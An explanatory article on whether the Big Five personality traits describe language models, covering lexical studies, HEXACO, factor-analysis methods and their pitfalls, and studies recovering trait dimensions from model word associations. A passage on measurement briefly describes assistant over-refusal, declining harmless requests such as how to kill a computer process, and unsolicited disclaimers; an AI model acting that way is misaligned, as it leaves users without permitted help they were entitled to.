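# Does the Big Five describe how language models behave? Finding the dimensions of machine personality

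## The Big Five, the lexical hypothesis and what is being asked of language models

The Big Five describes human personality using five broad traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists arrived at it by collecting the words people use to describe one another, having people rate themselves or their acquaintances on those words, and looking for words whose ratings rise and fall together. In the last few years, researchers have given Big Five questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and reported how agreeable or neurotic each one is. Far fewer studies have tested the separate question of whether models differ from one another along these five dimensions.

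Each trait is a contrast. Extraversion contrasts talkative, assertive people with silent, reserved ones, and agreeableness contrasts warmth and trust with hostility and selfishness. Conscientious people are organised and thorough rather than careless. Neuroticism includes nervousness and moodiness, and openness includes imagination and curiosity. These categories are deliberately broad. John and Srivastava (1999) note in *The Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* that "Big" refers to the breadth of the factors, each of which summarises many narrower characteristics.

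### From the dictionary to five factors

A trait is a lasting tendency. Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert, who made the classic inventory of English personality words in 1936, defined traits as "consistent and stable modes of an individual's adjustment to his environment". By this definition, "sociable" describes a trait, while "elated" describes a passing state. Traits are also comparative. Calling someone tidy is informative only because other people are less tidy. A quality that everyone had to the same degree would never show up as a dimension of personality, however much it mattered.

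Inferring traits from words depends on the lexical hypothesis, the claim that the personality differences that matter to people become words in their language. *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits* (Goldberg, 1993) traces the idea to Francis Galton, who in 1884 used a dictionary to estimate the number of English words for character. If the hypothesis is right, a dictionary contains a long list of candidate traits, built up over generations by speakers who weren't trying to support a psychological theory.

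Allport and Odbert went through an unabridged dictionary and collected every term that could distinguish one person's behaviour from another's, almost 18,000 in all. About 4,500 of these named traits. The rest were terms for temporary states, judgements such as "worthy" or "irritating", physical qualities and talents, along with some doubtful cases.

In the 1940s, 4,500 variables were too many to analyse, so Raymond Cattell cut them to 35, partly by grouping words of similar meaning. He then applied factor analysis, a method for replacing many correlated ratings with a few underlying dimensions, or factors. For example, if the people whom raters call talkative are usually the ones they call assertive and energetic, one factor can stand in for all three words. Cattell thought he had found at least a dozen factors, but other psychologists who reanalysed his variables could reproduce only five.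 Tupes and Christal, in research for the US Air Force, compared eight samples that ranged from airmen to graduate students, and in 1961 reported "five relatively strong and recurrent factors and nothing more of any consequence". John Digman, who had argued for ten, changed his mind in 1978 while preparing old data for a class. He found clerical errors in two of Cattell's studies, and saw that the studies agreed only when he extracted five factors rather than six or more.

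All of this work relied on Cattell's 35 variables, so the five factors might have been a property of his list. Warren Norman suspected this and compiled a better list, which Goldberg used to test the suspicion. Goldberg collected self-ratings on 1,710 adjectives and, in further samples, self- and peer ratings on 475 common ones. He found the same five factors, and they changed little when he extracted more. This is strong evidence for the Big Five in English, though few people rated the long list. Cutler and Condon (2022), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, put the number at about 300 undergraduates in the United States and Australia. The result is somewhat more credible because Goldberg had preferred a rival three-factor model, which he found more elegant, and gave it up because he kept finding five factors in his own data.

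### The number is in dispute for humans too

The Big Five has appeared less consistently in other languages. John and Srivastava noted in 1999 that the fifth factor was the weakest across languages. It looked like intellect in German, and more like rebelliousness in Dutch and Italian. Zhou, Saucier and colleagues (2009) counted 15 languages with suitable studies and found that the Big Five had appeared readily in only seven of them.

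The best-known alternative to the Big Five is HEXACO, whose six factors are honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. Honesty-humility sets sincerity and trustworthiness against boastfulness, hypocrisy and greed. A Hungarian study pointed towards a six-factor structure in 1994, and according to Saucier (2009), in *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies*, so did Italian and French studies. Many of the datasets that had confirmed the Big Five also yield the six factors if the analyst extracts one more. *A Six-Factor Structure of Personality-Descriptive Adjectives* (Ashton, Lee and colleagues, 2004) reported a similar six-factor solution in seven languages. HEXACO adds a trait to the Big Five and also redraws the boundaries of agreeableness and neuroticism.

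The journal editorial *New Developments in HEXACO Personality Research* (2019), drawing on a history by Gerard Saucier, argues that the English studies missed honesty because the early word lists contained too few adjectives about morality. A factor cannot emerge from words that nobody rated. Leaving honesty out also made prediction worse. In one laboratory experiment that the editorial describes, participants could punish an opponent with noise. Their aggressiveness was related to their honesty-humility scores but not to their agreeableness, even when the opponent provoked them heavily.

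Six may not be the final number of dimensions. De Raad and colleagues (2014), in *Towards a Pan-cultural Personality Structure*, compared 11 studies and found a common core of only three components, which they named dynamism, affiliation and order. The HEXACO editorial cites the same study as support for six. Both readings can be right if the languages share three dimensions most firmly and six is the most that recur with any regularity. In any case, the structure depends heavily on which trait words researchers select. Peabody and Goldberg (1989), in *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*, treated this selection as one of its determinants, and Goldberg adds that no increase in sample size can make up for it. A study of language models that starts from human trait words has the same problem.

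### What a language model does

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers train it by next-token prediction on enormous amounts of text, adjusting its internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. To produce text, the software picks a token, adds it to the end and repeats.

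The sampling temperature affects how a model picks its answer. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 80% and "disagree" 20%. At a temperature of 1, it disagrees 20% of the time. That falls to about 6% at 0.5 and rises to about 33% at 2. Near zero, it always agrees. The model itself doesn't change, so a researcher who runs one model a hundred times and treats the answers as a hundred subjects may be studying little more than the temperature setting.

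A base model has had only this training in prediction. It will continue a recipe as a recipe and an anxious teenager's diary in the teenager's voice. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further, on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, to respond to requests as a helpful assistant would. Users can still change that manner with a persona prompt, an instruction to answer or act as some described person. Without one, they get the default assistant. A base model has no such default, because nobody has chosen a character for it.

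### Three questions under one name

Researchers who write about the personality of language models have been asking at least three different things.

One question, which can be called the knowledge question, is whether a model has learned which human traits tend to occur together. People write about talkative friends who are also energetic, and a good predictor of text should pick that up. In *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024) gave base and instruction-tuned models a set of personal stories and measured how probable each of 100 trait adjectives was as a description of the writer. From those probabilities they recovered five dimensions and matched them to the Big Five. The subjects are the story writers, and the model is the rater. The writers were fictional, and GPT-4 wrote their stories from Big Five profiles,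 so the stories already differed along the Big Five before any model rated them.

The role-play question is whether the characters a model plays vary along the Big Five. A researcher might write a hundred persona prompts, have the model fill in a questionnaire under each, and analyse the answers as if a hundred people had given them. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026), a critical review of work on model personality, cites many studies in which models fit their answers to an assigned personality. This ability is useful for simulating survey respondents or creating game characters. But one model can supply all hundred characters, so differences among them don't show how that model differs from other models.

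The default question is whether default assistants differ from one another along the Big Five, with the models themselves as the subjects. Someone choosing between two assistants presumably wants to know this, and most readers will take a headline about an agreeable chatbot as a claim about it. There is little evidence that assistants do differ in this way. In most of the studies that Zierahn and colleagues reviewed, models scored high on openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism, with mixed results for extraversion. They read this as one socially desirable profile common to nearly all models. Perhaps that is a little too strong, since they also cite studies that found different profiles for different models, and developers who train every assistant to make a good impression could produce similar questionnaire answers from systems that behave quite differently.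 Still, if the models all score alike, the five dimensions have little variation to describe.

### Why knowing the human pattern is not the same as having it

Even if a language model has learned the Big Five, the Big Five may not describe how the model behaves by default.

Goldberg's own research distinguished between "external" data, in which people rated themselves or someone they knew, and "internal" data, in which people judged how similar trait words were in meaning. When Peabody and Goldberg analysed both kinds with the same representative set of 57 scales, they found similar but not identical structures, with five dimensions in the external data and six in the internal. So even for humans, researchers had to test how closely the meanings of trait words matched the ways people differ.

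The lexical hypothesis gives a reason to expect the structure of trait words to match the structure of human personality, because it holds that speakers developed these words to talk about real differences between people. Cutler and Condon, who extract relations between trait words from language models, acknowledge that their data reflect the meanings of words rather than judgements of anyone's behaviour. They do not think this is a problem, because under the lexical hypothesis the two have the same structure. This defence works well for a study of human personality, but it does not support a claim about differences among assistants, which English speakers were not describing when they developed words such as "moody".

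Suppose twenty assistants have all learned perfectly that organised people tend to be punctual and that warm people tend to be trusting. When a researcher has them describe strangers, all twenty reproduce the Big Five. But this shared knowledge doesn't constrain how the assistants differ from each other. They might be equally organised in their own work but vary in how long their answers are, how quickly they give way when a user objects, and how often they refuse requests. A factor analysis of their own behaviour could then find something like length, pliancy and caution, and none of the Big Five.

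A model's knowledge of how human traits go together could still affect its behaviour. In human writing, careless characters may tend to be rude as well. If further training made a model more careless, it might also become ruder, because it learned from text in which the same characters have both habits. Its default behaviour would then reflect some of the structure of human traits. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it can only be tested by measuring how assistants behave by default.

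### Measuring too little, and measuring something else

In testing, a construct is whatever a test is meant to measure. Construct under-representation occurs when a test misses important parts of the construct. For example, a driving test might never leave the car park. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct, such as when candidates fail a written driving test because they read slowly.

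Two habits of assistants show what under-representation would look like here. Over-refusal is the tendency to decline a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, as when a programmer asks how to kill a process on a computer and gets a refusal. Unsolicited disclaimers are warnings nobody asked for, such as advice to see a doctor in an answer about stretching. Users notice both habits, yet two assistants could have identical Big Five profiles while one refuses the programmer and the other helps. Over-refusal may just be the form that low openness, or anxious conscientiousness, takes in a machine, but a questionnaire with no items about refusing cannot show this. Researchers would have to measure refusals alongside the usual items, across many models, and see whether they go together. Early research on human personality missed a factor in a similar way, because the English word lists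 left out morality words. Zierahn and colleagues suggest other candidates for stable characteristics of models, including how strictly a model follows instructions and how readily it adapts.

"I am the life of the party", an item from a standard Big Five questionnaire, illustrates construct-irrelevant variance. Zierahn and colleagues single it out as inapplicable to language models. A person's strong agreement is reasonable evidence of extraversion because the person remembers how they behaved at parties, but a chatbot has never been to one. Suppose one assistant replies that as an AI it does not attend parties and picks the middle of the scale, while another plays along and picks the top. The second gets a higher extraversion score, but the researcher has only detected a difference in willingness to play along with the premise. Adding more items of the same kind would not help much. If every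 question about parties and small talk picks up that same willingness, the answers will be consistent with one another and the scale will look reliable.

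## How factor analysis finds dimensions and how they are checked

Factor analysis starts from a table of scores, with one row per subject and one column per questionnaire item. Researchers make several choices when reducing that table to a few dimensions, and some of the most commonly reported checks can give good results for a scale whose items don't all measure the same trait.

### The factor model

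The common factor model treats each item score as a weighted sum of a few unobserved factors, plus something particular to that item:

x = Λf + ε

Here x is the list of a subject's item scores and f is the subject's position on each factor. Λ (lambda) is a table of weights, which psychologists call loadings. ε is the part of the scores that the factors don't explain, a mixture of random error and anything specific to an item's wording. If the items and factors are standardised and the factors are uncorrelated, a loading is the correlation between an item and a factor.

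Nobody observes f, so the equation can't be solved for a single subject. But it does have a consequence that researchers can check across many subjects. If the unexplained parts are unrelated to the factors and to one another, the correlations among the items must be

R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

where R is the table of correlations and Ψ (psi) holds each item's unexplained variance. In words, to get the correlation between two items, multiply their loadings on each factor and add up the products. (For correlated factors, ΛΛᵀ becomes ΛΦΛᵀ, where Φ holds the correlations between the factors.) Software searches for the loadings whose implied correlations come closest to the observed ones.

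Suppose raters score people on six words. Talkative, outgoing and energetic each load 0.8 on a sociability factor and 0 on an orderliness factor. Organised, punctual and thorough each load 0 on sociability and 0.8 on orderliness, and the two factors are uncorrelated. Talkative and outgoing then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, as does every other pair within a group. Talkative and organised correlate at 0.8 × 0 + 0 × 0.8 = 0, as does every other pair that crosses the groups. Each item has a variance of 1, and its factor explains 0.64 of that, leaving 0.36 unexplained.

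In practice the researcher has only the correlations and has to work backwards from them, usually by computing the eigenvalues of the correlation table. Each eigenvalue is the variance along one direction in the data (a weighted combination of the items), in units where a single item has a variance of 1. For three items that all correlate at 0.64, the combination that weights them equally has an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.64 + 0.64 = 2.28. The two remaining directions, which contrast items within the group, each have an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. The six words form two such groups, so their eigenvalues are 2.28 twice and 0.36 four times, which add up to 6, the number of items. Two directions each account for more variance than two single items would, and the other four account for very little, so the data have two factors.

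### Choosing how many factors to keep

Eigenvalues from real data rarely divide so cleanly. One rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, on the grounds that a factor should explain more than a single item does. Another method is to draw a scree plot, which shows the eigenvalues in descending order, and look for the bend where they level off. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, applied both methods to 365 people's answers to a 60-item HEXACO questionnaire and found seven factors, although the questionnaire was designed to measure six.

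A factor can pass the rule of 1 by chance, because some unrelated items will correlate in any finite sample. Researchers use parallel analysis to account for this. They generate many sets of random data with the same numbers of subjects and items as the real data, average the eigenvalues at each rank, and keep a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the random average at the same rank.

The random benchmark depends heavily on the number of subjects. With 240 items, the largest eigenvalue in pure noise is about 3 for 375 independent subjects and about 16 for 25. Anyone who overstates the number of subjects will therefore keep too many factors.

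Even parallel analysis doesn't settle how many factors to keep. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) applied it to 25 models' answers to a questionnaire written for language models. It gave 19 factors, but Contreras kept five, after comparing solutions with five to nine factors on fit, replicability and ease of interpretation. Keeping five may well have been the better choice, since small quirks of wording can produce minor factors, but the number depends partly on the author's judgement.

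### Rotation and naming

Different sets of loadings can imply exactly the same correlations, even with the same number of factors. The two sets below do so for the six-word example.

| Item | Factor A | Factor B | Factor A, rotated | Factor B, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkative | 0.566 | 0.566 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Outgoing | 0.566 | 0.566 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Energetic | 0.566 | 0.566 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Organised | 0.566 | −0.566 | 0 | 0.8 |
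| Punctual | 0.566 | −0.566 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Thorough | 0.566 | −0.566 | 0 | 0.8 |

For talkative and organised, the unrotated loadings give 0.566 × 0.566 − 0.566 × 0.566 = 0, as the rotated ones do. But someone reading the unrotated loadings would report a general factor of being a capable, lively person, plus a contrast between sociable and orderly types, while someone reading the rotated loadings would report sociability and orderliness.

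Researchers usually rotate the factors towards simple structure, in which each item loads strongly on one factor and close to zero on the rest. Varimax rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated, while oblimin lets them correlate, which is more realistic for personality. Simple structure makes factors easier to interpret, but the idea that it also makes them truer is an assumption that researchers cannot test from the correlations.

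A person then names each factor based on the items with high loadings. Sometimes no trait name fits. In two GPT models that Peereboom and colleagues tested, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items with little else in common. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns that researchers may also treat two constructs as one because they share a label, and sensibly recommends names tied to what was measured, such as "response-organization tendency" instead of conscientiousness.

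### Principal component analysis

Many studies use principal component analysis instead of factor analysis and describe the results in nearly the same words. A component is a weighted sum of the items, chosen to carry as much of their total variance as possible. The method does not separate variance the items share from variance unique to each, so its loadings are higher. In the six-word example, each item loads √(2.28/3) = 0.87 on its component rather than 0.8. Multiplying two of these loadings to estimate the correlation between items gives 0.76, but the true correlation is 0.64.

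With many items and strong loadings, the gap between factor analysis and principal component analysis shrinks, and the two methods tend to group the items in the same way. They differ more in interpretation, since a factor is a hypothesis about something unobserved that causes the items to correlate, while a component only summarises them. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) used components with varimax rotation to examine the pattern in models' questionnaire answers, then tested it with confirmatory factor analysis.

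### Why a high alpha proves little

Cronbach's alpha is the most widely reported measure of reliability. It estimates how consistently a set of items ranks the subjects. For k standardised items with an average correlation of r̄,

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

The three sociability words have an alpha of 3 × 0.64 / (1 + 2 × 0.64) = 0.84, above the minimum of 0.7 that psychologists commonly accept.

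Alpha rises with the number of items as well as with their correlations, so a high alpha can be mistaken for evidence that a scale measures a single trait. Suppose each group is extended to ten words, every loading stays at 0.8, and all twenty words are combined into one scale. Half the words measure sociability, half measure orderliness, and the two traits are still unrelated. The average correlation across all pairs is only 0.30, but alpha is 0.90, which is excellent by the usual standard.

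Items can also correlate for reasons other than a trait, such as being paraphrases of one another, or because a language model tends to agree whatever the item says. Lin adds that when a model sees the whole questionnaire at once, very high consistency may mean that it is continuing a coherent story about a character rather than responding to each item separately. Lin prefers a related statistic, McDonald's omega, to alpha because alpha assumes that every item loads equally on the factor. Omega still depends on the factor model being right, so Sühr and colleagues decline to interpret either statistic when the factor model fits badly.

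### Confirmatory analysis and fit

Confirmatory factor analysis tests whether the factor model fits. The researcher specifies in advance which items belong to which factor, fixes the other loadings at zero, and measures how far the correlations implied by the model differ from the observed ones.

Most of the studies report two common fit indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) starts from a baseline model in which no items correlate, and gives the share of that baseline's misfit that the specified factors remove. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) averages the remaining misfit over the number of ways the model could have been wrong. Sühr and colleagues treat a CFI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA of at most 0.06 as acceptable.

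For the twenty-word scale, a one-factor model can at best account for the correlations within one group of ten words, leaving those within the other group unexplained. The model's CFI is 0.50 and its RMSEA is about 0.21, even though the scale's alpha is 0.90.

Sühr and colleagues found the same combination of high alpha and poor fit in real answers. They had Llama 2 fill in a Big Five questionnaire as a hundred different characters. When each prompt included the earlier items and answers, alpha averaged 0.94 across the five traits, and the CFI for a single factor per trait averaged 0.49. GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.92 and a CFI of 0.78.

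Poor fit is not decisive either, because human answers often miss the cut-offs too. The corresponding human CFI was 0.79, about the same as GPT-4's. Splitting each trait into three narrower parts raised the human figure to 0.90 and lowered GPT-4's to 0.55. On the HEXACO questionnaire, Peereboom and colleagues got a mediocre CFI of 0.75 for their human sample. The software found no solution for GPT-4, and for GPT-3.5 it returned correlations above 1 between factors, which is impossible. Comparing a model with people on the same questionnaire is more informative than applying a fixed threshold.

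### Deciding whether two factors are the same

Researchers often want to know whether a factor from one sample is the factor that someone found in another. Tucker congruence compares the two columns of loadings, a and b:

φ = Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²)

Suppose the sociability factor has loadings of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0, 0 and 0 in one sample, and 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1, 0 and 0.2 in another. The products of the paired loadings add up to 1.68. The squared loadings add up to 1.92 in the first sample and 1.54 in the second. The square root of 1.92 × 1.54 is 1.72, so φ = 1.68 / 1.72 = 0.98. By convention, factors with a φ of 0.95 or more are considered equivalent.

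However, φ can be well above zero even when two factors represent different dimensions. For example, a factor on which all six words load 0.7 mixes sociability with orderliness, so it differs from the first sample's factor, yet φ between the two is 0.71. Most loadings on a typical scale are positive, and any two columns of positive numbers have a φ above zero. Picking the best match among several factors raises φ further.

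In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) measured how much difference this makes. They had 37 language models answer workplace questionnaires as particular Lithuanian employees, and compared the resulting factors with those of the real employees. To estimate chance agreement, they shuffled the item labels 500 times and recalculated φ. On a 17-item scale of work engagement, φ averaged 0.86 with the real labels and 0.76 with the shuffled ones, and ten of the 37 models did no better than chance. A scale of work performance gave better evidence that the factors matched, although its average φ was lower, at 0.83. Shuffling cut that average to 0.37, and every model with a usable solution beat chance.

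### Measurement invariance

Comparing average scores between groups also requires measurement invariance, which means that two subjects with the same level of the trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to.

Measurement invariance has degrees. Configural invariance means that the same items go with the same factors in both groups. Metric invariance adds equal loadings. Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, where an intercept is the expected item score for a subject at a given point on the trait. A difference in the groups' averages can count as a difference in the trait only with scalar invariance, or its equivalent for ordered answer options.

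Suppose two developers build equally agreeable assistants, but one trains its assistant not to claim feelings. That assistant rates itself lower on "I sympathise with others' feelings". A researcher who compares average scores will wrongly report that it is less agreeable, because the item relates differently to agreeableness in the two assistants.

To test invariance, a researcher fits the factor model to both groups at once and checks whether forcing their loadings or intercepts to be equal makes the fit much worse. Neither Sühr and colleagues nor Peereboom and colleagues could run this test, because their factor models didn't fit the language models' answers. The test also needs many subjects in each group, so it can compare people with language models, or one family of models with another if the families are large. It can't compare two individual assistants unless the researcher counts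 something within each assistant as a subject.

### What counts as a subject

The factors describe whatever varies between the rows of the table. In human research each row is a person, but in studies of language models a row may be one of three different things.

If the rows are repeated runs of one model with the same prompt, all the variation comes from the random choice of tokens. Peereboom and colleagues collected about 400 such responses from each of three GPT models, varying the temperature. One model gave identical answers to several items every time, so they could not analyse its responses. The factors they found for the other two made no sense, whether the temperature was varied or fixed. They assumed that a model resembles a population, and acknowledge that nobody can validate a questionnaire on a single individual. If GPT-4 is more like an individual, its random variation should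 produce incoherent factors, and these are not evidence about whether GPT-4 differs from other models along the HEXACO dimensions.

If the rows are persona prompts, the variation comes from the descriptions the researcher wrote, and the factors show how one model links the traits of its characters. Sühr and colleagues point out that personas create the variation that statistical analysis needs. Without personas or any other change to the prompt, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the same answer to most items on every run, even at a temperature of 1. The researchers also got enough variation without personas by fixing each model's first answer at different points on the scale.

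The factors can describe differences between models only when each row of the data is a different model. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) uses such data, from 50 models and 45 questionnaires, and identifies one dominant dimension along which the models vary.

The same items can give different factors under different designs, because traits that correlate across the characters a model plays may not correlate across default assistants.

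Mixing the designs distorts the result. Suppose that across 25 models, scores for caution and for long answers correlate at 0.6, and that both scores vary from run to run, independently, by as much as they vary between models. A researcher who runs each model 30 times and pools all 750 rows will get a correlation of 0.30, because half the variance in each score is noise. Pooling more runs will not help. Averaging each model's 30 runs before computing the correlation gives 0.58.

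Lin distinguishes the unit of observation, here a single answer, from the unit of analysis, the level at which the researcher wants to draw a conclusion. If the conclusion is about how models differ, the 750 rows represent only 25 units, and treating the rows as independent subjects is pseudoreplication. With 750 independent subjects, the correlation between two unrelated items falls within 0.07 of zero 95% of the time. With 25, the range is about 0.40 either way. A correlation of 0.3 would therefore be overwhelming evidence of a relationship in the first case but unremarkable in the second, and more runs of the same 25 models would not change that.

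Researchers can average each language model's runs, or fit a multilevel model that separates variation between language models from variation within them. Lin suggests using at least 20 language models for the multilevel approach. Contreras kept the runs separate but gave each of a model's 15 runs in an analysis a weight of 1/15, so that every model counted once. None of these methods adds information beyond what the sampled models provide. Once their runs are averaged, 25 models can differ in at most 24 independent directions, however many items they answer.

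Even 25 may be too high a count, because models from one developer often share training data and methods. If one company's four models all write long answers and all add disclaimers, they can create a correlation between the two habits that doesn't exist among other developers' models. A sensible precaution is to repeat the analysis with each developer left out in turn. Splitting the runs into halves tests whether the answers are stable, but both halves contain the same models, so it can't show whether the factors would appear in a new set.

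### Types of validity

A factor that replicates in new subjects is still only a pattern in the answers. To argue that it measures a particular trait, researchers look at what its scores relate to.

Convergent validity means that scores relate as expected to other measures of the same trait or its opposite. In people, honesty-humility should correlate negatively with psychopathy, and in Peereboom and colleagues' human sample the correlation was −0.57. For GPT-3.5 it was +0.41, which has the wrong sign. For GPT-4 it was −0.24, which has the right sign but is weaker than in people. Taken alone, the GPT-4 result might have been read as support for using the questionnaire on that model, but GPT-4's answers had no coherent factors behind them, so one expected correlation is weak evidence of validity.

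Discriminant validity means that measures of different traits stay distinct. A common test divides the average correlation between items on different scales by the average correlation between items on the same scale. When this ratio is above 0.85, the scales are hard to tell apart. Among the real employees studied by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, a third of the pairs of scales had a ratio above 0.85. When language models answered as those employees, an average of two thirds did. The models' answers seem to have merged separate qualities into something like an overall rating of the employee as good or bad, though the study did not test why.

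A scale has predictive validity if its scores predict something outside the questionnaire, called the external criterion. In Lin's example, a neuroticism scale should predict how many negative emotion words a model uses when it writes. The criterion has to be independent, and persona prompts make that difficult. If the prompt describes an anxious person, the model will choose anxious answers and write anxious prose. The two will correlate because the same instruction produced both, so the correlation is not evidence of how the model writes without a persona.

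### Correcting for unreliability

A weak correlation with behaviour can mean that the questionnaire does not track the behaviour, or that one of the measures is noisy. Charles Spearman proposed a correction for the noise in 1904:

corrected r = r / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Suppose a caution scale has a reliability of 0.9, human ratings of how cautiously each model behaves have a reliability of 0.4, and the two correlate at 0.30. The square root of 0.9 × 0.4 is 0.6, so the corrected correlation is 0.30 / 0.6 = 0.50. The highest correlation we would expect to observe is 0.6, even if the scale and the ratings reflected exactly the same trait. An observed correlation of 0.03 would be corrected only to 0.05, so noisy ratings could not explain why it is so low.

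The correction magnifies uncertainty along with the estimate. With 25 models, a correlation of 0.30 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.62. Dividing by 0.6 widens the interval to between −0.18 and just over 1, without accounting for error in the reliabilities themselves. If the reliability of the ratings were 0.2, the corrected figure would be 0.71 instead of 0.50. If the questionnaire's reliability of 0.9 is an alpha that is high largely because models tend to agree with items, the correction also treats that tendency as part of the trait.

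## The Big Five in the trait words language models have learned

Researchers can look for personality dimensions in a language model without giving it a questionnaire. They measure how closely it associates trait words with one another, or with descriptions of people, and run a factor analysis on those associations. These studies test whether a model has learned which human traits tend to go together. Most find that it has, but they recover anywhere from one dimension to all five.

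### Correlations without subjects

Cutler and Condon used DeBERTa, a Microsoft model that fills in missing words anywhere in a sentence instead of predicting only the next one. They gave it sentences such as "Those close to me say I have a ___ ___ and generous personality", replacing "generous" with a different adjective each time. At each blank, the model produces a vector, a list of 1,024 numbers, which it uses to compute which words are likely to appear beside the adjective. Cutler and Condon averaged the vectors at the two blanks to get a profile of the adjective.

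If "generous" and "kind" make similar words likely in the blanks, their two lists of numbers will be highly correlated. Cutler and Condon calculated this correlation for every pair among 435 familiar adjectives. They compared the results with a survey that Gerard Saucier and Lewis Goldberg published in 1996, which contains 899 ratings on the same words, some self-ratings and some ratings of acquaintances. Each row of the survey's table is a rating of a person, while each row of the model's table is a position in the vector and doesn't represent a person.

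The two tables agreed on the sign of the correlation for 75% of the 94,395 pairs. Most of the disagreements involved pairs whose correlation in the survey was close to zero. In 4.5% of all pairs, the correlation was statistically significant in the survey and had the opposite sign in the model. Cutler and Condon conclude that about 96% of the significant correlations agreed in sign, but this is too high because the 4.5% is a share of all pairs, not of the significant ones. Fewer than half of the survey's correlations must have been significant, since their median size was 0.069 and significance at the level they used requires about 0.086. More than 9% of the significant correlations must therefore have had the opposite sign in the model. The agreement is still close for data from such different sources.

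The model's correlations were also stronger, averaging 0.25 in absolute value compared with 0.09 in the survey. Cutler and Condon infer that human ratings mostly reflect the meanings of the words, plus a lot of noise. They think this noise comes more from differences between people, "that is, personality", than from raters understanding the words differently. If they are right, the model's data on trait words are less noisy partly because they don't include those differences between people.

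### Three dimensions, or one

Cutler and Condon ran a principal component analysis on each table and compared the unrotated components using Tucker congruence. The first three components had coefficients of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79. By the guideline they cite, coefficients between 0.85 and 0.94 indicate fair similarity, so only the first component reaches that standard. In the model's data, this is the largest component. It has high loadings for "amiable", "sincere" and "generous", and resembles agreeableness. The second contrasts "impetuous" and "excitable" with "sedate" and "restrained", much as extraversion does. The third contrasts "exacting" and "strict" with "lax" and "gullible", which is roughly conscientiousness, although gullible people aren't necessarily careless.

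Neuroticism and openness did not appear as separate dimensions. The model's fourth component combined "emotional" and "melancholic" with "philosophical" and "complex", and only seven of the 435 adjectives had their highest loading on the fifth. Varimax rotation did not separate the two traits. The rotated components matched the survey's agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness with similarities of 0.79 to 0.85, but neuroticism and openness each resembled some other component more than its own counterpart.

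Cutler and Condon had considered many models and sentences before settling on these, so their combination might have been unusually favourable. To check, they tried eight sentences, including one about in-laws and one about an arch enemy, three more word lists, and 17 more models. The first three components held up in seven of the eight sentences and in every word list, including Allport and Odbert's list of almost 18,000 terms. The choice of model mattered more, but none of the 18 models recovered neuroticism or openness as a separate dimension.

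Even the largest component may not reflect personality. When Cutler and Condon gave a multilingual model the adjectives in both English and Spanish, the largest component separated the English words from the Spanish ones.

Based on their results, Cutler and Condon doubt that neuroticism and openness are among the most basic dimensions of human personality. The survey offers some support for this. When they extracted three components from it instead of five, they got almost exactly the Big Five's agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness, with congruences of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.94, so the other two dimensions are additions to a stable core of three. But they also accept that neuroticism and openness are well-established traits that psychologists can measure reliably. People may differ a great deal in how much they worry even if words about worry don't form a distinct region in a language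 model.

Even the agreeableness component may measure admirable qualities in general more than kindness. It was about as large as the next two components combined, and "intelligent" loaded on it at 0.77, almost as highly as "kind" at 0.78. In *The general factor of personality (GFP) in natural language* (2025), van der Linden, Cutler and colleagues used language models to test for such a scale in three sets of trait words from classic lexical studies. They found a general factor running from socially undesirable traits to desirable ones. It correlated at 0.86 with the general factor in Saucier and Goldberg's survey data, and the finding held across different prompts and statistical methods.

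The general factor and Cutler and Condon's three dimensions can summarize much the same correlations at different levels of detail. Most trait words imply some praise or blame, so the first unrotated component tends to separate good qualities from bad. Rotation then spreads that contrast across several dimensions.

In a survey of people, a general factor may appear either because some people really are better than others on most traits or because raters who like someone praise them for everything. Correlations between word vectors can't reflect either directly, because nobody is being rated. They can only show that people use words of praise in similar contexts, not why they do.

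### Five dimensions from stories written to have five

Suh and colleagues added people to the data, using the fictional writers of GPT-4's stories. For each story, they measured the log-probability (the natural logarithm of the probability) that Llama and Mixtral models assigned to each of 100 adjectives as a description of the writer. The average for "introverted" was −5.7, or about 1 in 300, and the average for "unenvious" was −20.0, or about 1 in 500 million. Much of this difference reflects how common the words are, so they subtracted each adjective's average across all the stories. The result shows whether a particular story makes the adjective more or less likely than usual.

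This produced a table, X, with 208 rows for the stories and 100 columns for the adjectives. Suh and colleagues split it up using singular value decomposition:

X = UΣVᵀ

U gives each story's position on each dimension, V gives each adjective's weight on each dimension, and Σ holds the singular values, which show the size of each dimension. For a table with its column averages removed, this is the same calculation as a principal component analysis that doesn't standardise the columns. The squared singular values give each dimension's share of the variance. The top five dimensions accounted for 74.3% of the variance, and the sixth was clearly smaller than the fifth.

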